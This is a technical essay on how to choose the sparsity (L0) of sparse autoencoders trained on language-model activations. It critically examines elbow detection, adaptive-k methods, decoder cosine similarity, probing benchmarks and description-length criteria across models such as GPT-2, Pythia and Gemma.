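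The same formula implies a steep first drop. In GPT-2, where $w$ is 97%, the error must fall from 100% to 3% or less as soon as the SAE covers PC1, and in principle a latent or two can do that. The latents don't even have to fire on most tokens. In Qwen Scope, a public suite of SAEs for Qwen models, removing about 0.8% of the activations was enough to eliminate nearly all of PC1's effect. A BatchTopK SAE could thus explain about 99% of the variance with an average of 0.01 active latents per token. (These are calculations from the variance shares. The experiments mostly fix $k$ at 64 and don't trace the curve.)

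On logarithmic axes, the factor $1-w$ only shifts the curve down, and its shape stays the same wherever the SAE reconstructs PC1 well. The trouble comes on linear axes that start at $k = 0$. If the plot runs from $k = 0$ to $k = d$, as suggested earlier for Kneedle, and $E_{\text{rest}}$ follows $k^{-0.5}$, Kneedle's point is

$$k^* = \left(\frac{(1-w)\,d}{2}\right)^{2/3}.$$

| Model and layer | Variance in PC1 | Kneedle's point without PC1 | Kneedle's point with PC1 |
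|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 97.0% | 53 | 5 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 6 | 93.4% | 53 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 78.1% | 110 | 40 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 14 | 99.9% | 148 | under 2 |
| Pythia-1.4B, layers 3 and 12 | 93–94% | 102 | 16–17 |
| Pythia-1.4B, layer 23 (last) | 11% | 102 | 94 |

Although the assumed power law has no bend, the elbow in Pythia-1.4B would be at the same value in an early and a middle layer, and almost six times higher in the last layer. Someone could easily mistake this for a sign that the model uses more features in its last layer.

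Trained SAEs may extend the steep stretch beyond the first latent or two, because they rarely represent PC1 with a single latent. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 latents per dictionary that each capture a small part of it. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with PC1. At small $k$, fewer of these latents can fire together, and even small errors on PC1 noticeably raise the total error. In GPT-2, a 1% error on PC1 adds about one percentage point to the total, while everything else can add at most 3 points. As $k$ grows and the error on PC1 shrinks, the curve could bend even on log-log axes.

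The severity of this problem in a released suite depends mostly on how the activations were prepared. The table gives the median ratio of the error outside PC1 to the total error, so a value near 1 means PC1 makes little difference.

| Suite | Error outside PC1 ÷ total error |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02–1.05 |
| Pythia SAEs | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen Scope, all tokens | 98.8 |
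| Qwen Scope, without extremely long vectors | about 1.03 |

For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the ratio is 1.03 on the normalised activations they were trained on and 10.9 on the original ones. Anyone comparing bends across suites should therefore plot the error outside PC1, or at least scale every activation to the same length first. Dropping the first token of each text is not always enough. It reduces PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

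### Can one number serve all tokens?

Even within one layer, there is little reason to expect a full stop and a technical term to activate the same number of features. Zaher and colleagues found that the number of active latents per token in Gemma Scope has such a heavy tail that they had to exclude extreme tokens to get a stable average. Two proposed SAE designs account for this variation by letting $k$ differ between inputs.

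AdaptiveK, the method of Yao and colleagues, sets $k$ from an estimate of how complex the text is. GPT-4.1-mini first rates texts from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of concepts. A linear probe then learns to predict the rating from the language model's activation at the last token. On Pythia-70M the predictions correlate with the ratings at 0.72, with a typical error of 1.4 points. The SAE converts the predicted rating into a number of active latents,

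$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max}-k_{\min}}{1+e^{-s(u-0.5)}},$$

where $u$ is the rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and $s$ sets the steepness. With the stated limits of 20 and 320, a text in the middle of the scale gets 170 latents.

In an example on Pythia-160M, the simplest texts get 103 active latents and the most complex get 394. The second figure is above the stated maximum, so the example presumably used other settings. The formula assigns these counts, and different limits would have given a different spread, so the counts don't measure how much the number of features varies. The main experiments use only the last token of each text, so they compare texts and provide little information about how tokens within a text differ.

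Yao and colleagues report lower error than SAEs with a fixed $k$ at the same average sparsity, which is some evidence that complex texts need more latents. Shuffling the complexity ratings between texts and retraining would be a good control. If the error were still lower by as much, complexity would not be the explanation.

Approximate feature activation (AFA), from *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, uses the length of the activation vector instead. If the active features are nearly perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives

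$$\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2 \approx \sum_i f_i^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The SAE therefore adds latents, strongest first, until the length of its list of activations matches the length of the input. An additional loss term trains the two lengths to agree.

If every active feature had strength 1, the squared length would equal the number of active features, but otherwise it doesn't determine that number. A vector of length 10 could contain a hundred features of strength 1 or four of strength 5. When many features are weak, the stopping point is also sensitive to small errors in the activations. With squared strengths of $1/i^2$ again, the lengths match after about 30 latents if the encoder overestimates every activation by 1%, and after about 15 if it overestimates by 2%.

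The paper proves an error bound for the approximation, but the bound is too loose to be useful. It gives an upper limit on the error only if the largest cosine between any two of the $h$ decoder directions is below $1/(h-1)$. For the paper's GPT-2 SAEs, which have 12,288 latents, the threshold is 0.00008, while two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. The approximation may still work well in practice, since positive and negative overlaps between the active features partly cancel. If the 768-dimensional directions were random and the strengths equal, the squared length would typically be off by about 5%.

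AFA had the lowest reconstruction error of the tested methods at layers 6 and 8 of GPT-2, but not at layer 7. It needed a weight of 1/32 on the extra loss term, and other weights gave worse results than TopK, so researchers must choose this weight instead of $k$. These results concern reconstruction and don't establish how widely the true number of features varies.

### What averaging does to the bend

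Suppose for a moment that AdaptiveK's counts were right, and that tokens had anywhere from 103 to 394 equally strong features, with every number in between equally common. The average would be about 248. With a correct dictionary and TopK, the error would fall like this:

| $k$ | Every token has 248 features | Tokens have 103 to 394 features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60% |
| 150 | 40% | 41% |
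| 200 | 19% | 26% |
| 250 | 0% | 14% |
| 300 | 0% | 6% |
| 350 | 0% | 1% |

The corner becomes a gradual curve spanning almost a factor of four in $k$, much wider than in the earlier Poisson example. On linear axes, Kneedle would pick 317 in a sweep from 50 to 800 and 357 in a sweep from 50 to 1,600, both well above the average. In Pythia-160M, 394 is also more than half of the dimension, well above the limit of a fifth suggested earlier.

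The curves would look different if tokens fell into a few distinct kinds. If 80% of tokens have 20 features and the rest have 100, the average is 36. A TopK curve then bends at 20, where its slope drops to a fifth of its previous value, and again at 100. A BatchTopK curve has a single sharp corner at 36, even though no token has 36 features, so such a corner is not evidence that tokens have similar numbers of features.

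One could check for this with little compute by taking existing SAEs from a BatchTopK or JumpReLU sweep, sorting the evaluation tokens into groups, such as punctuation, common words, rare words and code, and plotting each group's error against its own L0. If the groups' curves bend at different places, the corner in the pooled curve is an average over them, and it will move when the mix of text changes.

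## Checking a candidate bend against evidence outside the curve

A bend that recurs across layers, models and kinds of token still only describes reconstruction error. In the toy models, a dictionary of blended features could have lower error than the correct one, so it is useful to check the bend against other properties of the same SAEs. At the right L0, decoder directions should have little of other features mixed in, and latents should detect known concepts well. Some researchers also expect the right SAE to give an unusually short description of the activations.

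### Overlap between decoder directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose decoder pairwise cosine similarity, or $c_{\text{dec}}$, as a sign of a wrong L0. For an SAE with $h$ latents and decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, it is

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)\right|,$$

the average overlap over all pairs of latents. The calculation needs only the SAE's weights, so anyone can run it on a published SAE without any text.

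Blending raises $c_{\text{dec}}$ when many latents take in a piece of the same feature. Suppose that each latent has its own feature $\mathbf{f}_i$ plus some of a common feature $\mathbf{g}$, and that all these features are perpendicular:

$$\mathbf{d}_i = \sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\;\mathbf{f}_i + \gamma_i\,\mathbf{g}.$$

Two latents then overlap only through $\mathbf{g}$, and their cosine is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. With the correct dictionary every $\gamma_i$ is zero, and so is $c_{\text{dec}}$.

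In the 50-feature toy model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is lowest at the true L0 of 11 and rises on both sides. With 25 latents instead of 50, the minimum moves to 7.6, the expected L0 at that width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the 50 features in 40 dimensions, so that the features themselves overlapped, the minimum stayed at roughly 11 across five seeds.

However, the toy data favour the measure. If the true features are perpendicular, no dictionary can have less overlap than the correct one, so the experiment tests only whether training at the wrong L0 produces overlap. A language model may well use overlapping directions for related concepts, such as "cat" and "dog", in which case the dictionary with the least overlap would be the wrong one.

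The measure is also much less sensitive in a large model. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, random directions already have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. The next table shows how much different kinds of blending would add, if the features pointed in random directions and the SAE had 32,768 latents:

| Blending | $c_{\text{dec}}$ | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0166 | |
| Every latent contains the same feature, $\gamma = 0.05$ | 0.0167 | 0.7% |
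| Every latent contains the same feature, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 0.0185 | 11% |
| Every latent contains the same feature, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 0.0404 | 143% |
| Latents blend in pairs, with a cosine of 0.3 within each pair | 0.0166 | under 0.1% |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect systematic blending to dominate the random overlap. By this calculation, that requires a $\gamma$ well above 0.1 in a large share of the latents. Blending within pairs, like the earlier merger of "dog" and "poodle", is almost undetectable because it affects so few of the 537 million pairs of latents.

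A low $c_{\text{dec}}$ alone doesn't show that a dictionary is good. An untrained SAE with random decoder directions would score about 0.017, the same as a perfect dictionary of random features. Dead latents probably stay fairly close to their random starting directions, so if a sweep has many of them at low L0, its latents would look less blended there than they are. This would hide a rise in $c_{\text{dec}}$ at low L0, not create one.

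### The sweeps on Gemma and Llama

The language-model tests include BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, with three seeds per setting, and tested the latents on more than 100 probing tasks, which measure how well a few latents detect a known concept. As L0 increases, $c_{\text{dec}}$ falls steeply and then levels off, with an "elbow" near an L0 of 200. Probing scores peak at about the same L0.

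This elbow is in $c_{\text{dec}}$, not in the reconstruction error, so it isn't evidence of a bend in the trade-off curve. The two curves don't have to bend at the same place. For example, the error curve for the SAEBench TopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B has no corner near 200.

At layer 12, $c_{\text{dec}}$ has a clearer minimum, at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK and 250–300 for JumpReLU. The first version of the paper used a different measure at this layer, the Nth decoder projection. This is the $(N \times b)$-th largest of the $b \times h$ projections of $b$ activation vectors onto the $h$ decoder directions, where $N$ should be well above any plausible L0. The value should be close to zero when latents are clean, because most latents are unrelated to most tokens, and is higher when latents are blended. For both $N = 700$ and $N = 10{,}000$, it was lowest at an L0 of 200–250. This supports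 the $c_{\text{dec}}$ result only modestly, because both measures respond to the same contamination of the decoder.

A bigger problem is how to read an L0 off the plot. At layer 5 of Gemma, the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ is in the flat stretch to the right of the elbow. The toy models support choosing the minimum, but the L0 of 200 for this layer comes from choosing the elbow. That choice is partly justified, because in the paper's plots $c_{\text{dec}}$ changes little just above the correct L0, so a little noise can move the minimum far to the right. But choosing an elbow has all the difficulties with axes and range described earlier.

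The flat stretch also caused trouble for the paper's procedure for finding the correct L0 automatically during training. The procedure changes L0 every 100 steps, estimates the slope of $c_{\text{dec}}$ from the effect, and gives that slope to an ordinary optimiser. It also adds a small bias to keep L0 moving down through the flat region. (The formula as printed makes the slope more negative, which would push L0 up under gradient descent, so it probably has a sign error.) The procedure worked very well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models, partly because $c_{\text{dec}}$ takes many steps to respond and the optimiser easily overshoots.

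The resolution of the layer-12 sweep is uneven too. In the first version, L0 increases in steps of 10 up to 250, then in wider steps up to 2,500 to save compute. The reported minimum of 200–250 ends where the steps widen, so its upper end is less certain than its lower end.

The match between Gemma and Llama is weaker evidence than it looks, because their residual streams have similar dimensions (2,304 and 2,048) and their SAEs have the same number of latents. An L0 of 200 is 9% of the dimension in Gemma and 10% in Llama. If the elbow depended on the dimension or the number of latents instead of the features, it would still be in about the same place in both models. Repeating the sweep on Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions, would help distinguish these explanations. An elbow at an L0 of about 70, or 9% of the dimension, would suggest that the dimension sets it.

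The difference between architectures at layer 12 also complicates the idea of one correct L0. The JumpReLU minimum is 25–50% higher than the BatchTopK one, even though the language model and layer are the same. In histograms for a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750, some latents appear to fire too much and others too little, as one would expect from BatchTopK's single cutoff. This may explain the difference, since JumpReLU has separate thresholds and can avoid the problem. As L0 increases in the sweeps, the BatchTopK cutoff falls, as expected, but the JumpReLU thresholds rise on average. The authors suggest that this rise may offset a simultaneous increase in the encoder's biases.

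If some latents in an SAE can fire too often while others fire too rarely, then average L0 is too crude to have an exactly correct value. At best, both kinds of error are small over a range of L0 values, so we would expect $c_{\text{dec}}$ to have a broad minimum.

The paper's claim has become more cautious. The abstract of the first version presents a method to "determine the correct L0 value" for an SAE, while the ICML 2026 abstract describes a proxy metric that "can help guide the search" for it. The first version covered only layer 12 of Gemma, and the later one adds layers 5 and 20 and one layer of Llama. According to the paper, there is no reason to expect different behaviour elsewhere, but three of Gemma's 26 layers and one layer of a second model are little evidence for a general rule.

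They nevertheless conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. Most SAEs in their survey of Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAEs, have an L0 below 100. The conclusion that L0 is too low is more secure than the figure of 200, because $c_{\text{dec}}$ falls steeply and probing improves as L0 rises from low values. But the survey includes SAEs of other widths and on other models, for which the sweeps provide no target L0.

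### What the probing peak adds

In sparse probing, a researcher picks the latents most informative about a known concept, such as whether a text is in French, and trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. At layer 12 of Gemma, probing scores were highest at an L0 of 200–250, both for probes using one latent and for those using sixteen.

Some peak would be likely even if the model had no natural number of active features. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, single latents became better detectors only until L0 came close to the dimension of the activations, and an improvement followed by a decline produces a peak. The existence of the peak is therefore less notable than its closeness to where $c_{\text{dec}}$ levels off.

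That agreement has some value because the two measures use different halves of the SAE. Chanin tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by shuffling the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent was paired with another latent's direction. The probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857 on one set of tasks and stayed at 0.881 on another. Probing therefore depends only on when and how strongly the latents fire, whereas $c_{\text{dec}}$ depends only on the decoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* points out that a latent can have exactly the right decoder direction and still almost never be selected by TopK. In that work's toy SAEs, the match between a latent's direction and the target feature correlated at 0.66 with how specifically removing the latent affected that feature.

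The agreement could still have a cause other than the correct L0. For example, if the sparse SAEs were undertrained, their latents might be poor detectors and have messy decoder directions. One could test this by training the sparsest SAEs for longer and checking whether both curves keep their shape.

Chanin's study also indicates how precisely a probing peak can be located. Chanin is also the first author of the $c_{\text{dec}}$ work, so the study is not an independent check on it, but many of the study's findings are unfavorable to the benchmarks that work relies on. For one-latent probes on 113 tasks, repeating the evaluation on the same Gemma Scope SAE with new seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.001 in accuracy. Two SAEs evaluated once each need to differ by about 0.004 for the difference to be reliable, or by 0.008 with five-latent probes.

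These thresholds don't account for noise from training. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and a different version scored best for each seed when tested with sixteen-latent probes. The versions differed from each other much less than an SAE with an L0 of 20 differs from one with an L0 of 200, so the broad shape of the probing curve is probably right. It is much harder to tell whether an L0 of 200 is better than 150 or 250, and three seeds may not be enough.

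Probing probably also favours a somewhat high L0. A latent that fires weakly on many irrelevant tokens is a bad detector if every firing counts, but a probe can set its own threshold and ignore weak activations. Chanin's 35 SAEs on synthetic data show the consequence. On features that the SAEs had enough latents to cover, alone or in combination with others, the rank correlation of probing with the match between directions was 0.48 to 0.87, while its correlation with F1 was only −0.22 to 0.52.

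F1 is highest at a lower L0 than the directional match is. It falls steadily over the whole sweep in four of the five architectures, including BatchTopK, and peaks at an L0 of about 25–30 in Matryoshka SAEs. A researcher who used probing to choose an L0 would therefore tend to choose a higher value than one who cared about accurate firing. The L0 of 200 found in Gemma may also be higher than the best value for accurate firing. The synthetic sweep stops at 45, not far above the data's true L0 of 34, so it can't show how sharply probing performance declines when L0 is several times too high.

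### Description length

Another way to choose an SAE is to ask how many bits it takes to describe the activations. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending activation vectors to a friend in two parts: a code for each vector, and the decoder that turns the codes back into vectors. For each token, the sender has to state which latents are active and how strongly. With a dictionary of $D$ latents and $B$ bits for each strength, this takes at most about

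$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) \text{ bits per token.}$$

One check uses the minimum description length (MDL) principle, under which the best description is the shortest adequate one. The researcher sets a maximum acceptable error, trains SAEs of different widths and sparsities that meet it, and picks the one with the shortest code. Sending the decoder adds little to the code length per token because its bits are spread across all tokens. For an SAE with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B, at 8 bits per number, the decoder adds 1.2 bits per token over 500 million tokens.

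Description length can be lowest at an L0 between the extremes, because at a given error a sparser SAE needs a wider dictionary. Lowering L0 means sending fewer latents, but each one takes more bits to identify. Ayonrinde and colleagues found such a minimum when they compared BatchTopK SAEs with a mean squared error of about 0.015 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. At the minimum, the latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Denser SAEs had latents for small fragments or points, and sparser ones had latents that resembled whole digits from the training data.

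That result is encouraging, since strokes are arguably the natural parts of a digit, but the paper contains no such sweep on a language model. It does give an example for GPT-2, where an SAE with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 numbers directly. At the other extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. The paper puts this at 13,993 bits, but it appears to have multiplied two terms that should be added. The formula gives 7 + 1,999, or about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest code, but it explains only 93% of the variance, while the alternatives are exact.

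In the range of SAEs that people can train on language models, the code length may not have a minimum at all. Halving L0 shortens the code unless the extra width doubles the cost of each latent. With a million latents and 7 bits per strength, each latent costs 27 bits, so the dictionary would have to grow to about 140 trillion latents before halving L0 stopped paying off. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 gives the width needed to keep the unexplained variance at 30%:

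| $k$ | Latents needed | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 410,000 | 3,280 |
| 64 | 1.9 million | 1,780 |
| 32 | 16 million | 990 |

The largest trained SAE had 16 million latents, so the best choice by this criterion is the sparsest feasible SAE. A more careful code, based on how often each latent fires, would change the numbers, but only a large change could reverse the order.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method requires SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. This is a serious limitation in practice because every SAE in an ordinary sweep at one width has a different error, so code length alone can't rank them. To match errors, the researcher has to train SAEs across a grid of widths and sparsities and discard most of them. The answer also depends on the error level chosen. If 20 equally strong, perpendicular features are active on every token, a tolerance of 25%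 allows an SAE with 15 active latents, while a tolerance below 5% requires all 20.

Including the bits needed to send the error removes the requirement. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) adds up the bits for the code, the remaining error and the dictionary, using activations from DINOv3, a vision model. It compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose latents switch on in blocks, and finds that the block version needs fewer total bits at every width and sparsity tested. One reason is that a single label identifies a whole block of latents.

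But the total can have a minimum even when the data have no natural number of active features. If the error is spread evenly over $d$ dimensions like Gaussian noise, sending it to a fixed precision costs $\tfrac{d}{2}\log_2 E$ bits plus a constant, where $E$ is the squared error. Suppose that $E$ follows a power law $k^{-a}$. The total is then lowest at

$$k^* = \frac{a\,d}{2\ln 2\,(B + \log_2 D)}.$$

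For the SAEBench TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, $d$ is 2,304, $D$ is 16,384, and $a$ is about 0.25 at the sparse end. With $B = 7$, the minimum is at about 20 active latents, or about 25 with a more efficient way of naming them. A power law has no special $k$, so the location of the minimum comes from the slope, the dimension $d$ and the number of bits needed to name a latent, and doubling $d$ would double it.

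*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats the sparsity–reconstruction curve as a rate–distortion curve, which in information theory gives the smallest number of bits needed to stay within each level of error. The paper uses the number of active latents in place of bits. Because such a curve describes what is achievable at each level of error but doesn't select a point, the paper adds polysemanticity as a third quantity. It defines polysemanticity in terms of the features that generated the data, which are unknown for a language model.

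Description length is more useful for choosing between two dictionaries that reconstruct equally well. In the earlier two-feature example, $\mathbf{f}_1$ was active on 80% of tokens and $\mathbf{f}_2$ on 40%, always together with $\mathbf{f}_1$. Reconstruction error could not distinguish the correct dictionary, with an L0 of 1.2, from a merged one with an L0 of 0.8. If each latent has its own code and the strengths are fixed, the correct dictionary takes $H(0.8) + H(0.4) = 1.69$ bits per token, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. The merged one takes $2H(0.4) = 1.94$ bits. Minimizing description length (MDL) therefore favors the correct dictionary, despite its higher L0.

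But this preference, and therefore the favoured L0, depends on the coding scheme as well as the data. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that a hierarchical code, which sends "bird" only if "animal" is active, is shorter for features of this kind. With a code that makes full use of the dependence between latents, both dictionaries in the example take 1.52 bits, and the preference disappears. If the strengths always vary together and take 7 bits each, the merged dictionary takes fewer bits, 7.5 against 10.1.

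### How far the signals agree

Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is the best place to compare the signals, because several of them are available there:

| Signal | Depends on | Favoured L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nth decoder projection | Decoder and activations | 200–250 |
| $c_{\text{dec}}$, BatchTopK | Decoder | About 200 |
| $c_{\text{dec}}$, JumpReLU | Decoder | 250–300 |
| Probing with 1 or 16 latents | Encoder | 200–250 |
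| Description length with error included | Code and error | 20–25, by the calculation above |
| Squared error | Encoder and decoder | No bend |

The first four rows agree well, but they amount to roughly two pieces of evidence, one from the decoder and one from the encoder, and all come from the same research group's sweeps. The description-length estimate differs from theirs by a factor of about ten, but it depends on the dimension and the coding scheme, so it is weak evidence against them.

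It is less clear whether other benchmarks peak in the same place. Feature absorption occurs when the latent for a general feature doesn't fire because a more specific latent fires instead. For example, a latent for "starts with S" might not fire on "short" because the latent for "short" already contains that direction. This reduces the number of active latents, so the pressure to be sparse encourages it. Absorption should therefore decrease as L0 rises, perhaps without any turning point. A low absorption score would then be evidence against a very low L0 but couldn't identify the correct one. Chanin excludes absorption from the study because it measures one specific failure rather than overall quality.

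A peak in disentanglement would be better evidence than a peak in probing. RAVEL, a benchmark in SAEBench, checks whether a researcher can use latents to change one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, without changing others, such as its language. Shuffling the decoder lowered the disentanglement score from 0.697 to 0.290, so the score depends on the decoder as well as on which latents fire. The SAEs that Chanin trained on Gemma have a $k$ of 50 or 100, both below the suspected optimum, so they can't show where disentanglement peaks.

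Noise rules out some of the alternatives. The thresholds below are for a single evaluation of each SAE:

| Benchmark | Smallest reliable difference | Depends on the decoder? |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 1 latent, 113 tasks | 0.004 | No |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.004 | Yes |
| Automated interpretation | 0.016 | No |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.031 | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.083 | Yes |

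In automated interpretation, one language model describes a latent and a second uses the description to predict when the latent fires. The last two benchmarks remove selected latents and measure the effect on probes. Chanin recommends against using either. With 500 latents removed, both scores get worse as an SAE trains, and spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs even at its standard setting. A peak in either score would therefore be weak evidence for a candidate bend at the same L0.

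Even the better benchmarks may disagree about neighbouring points in a sweep. Among benchmarks that could distinguish the SAEs, Chanin found an average rank correlation of 0.44 across four very different SAEs and 0.08 across four similar ones. SAEs with L0s of 180 and 220 are probably closer to the similar set, so benchmark peaks at exactly the same L0 would be more surprising than peaks spread over a range of about 50.

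To test a candidate bend, one could compute $c_{\text{dec}}$, one-latent probing scores and RAVEL disentanglement scores for every SAE in the sweep, with several training seeds near the bend. SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only on Gemma-2-2B, so the first such test would have to use that model. One could also compute $c_{\text{dec}}$ for the SAEs trained on Gaussian noise in the earlier control. If it also levels off near 200 for them, the elbow can't be evidence about features.
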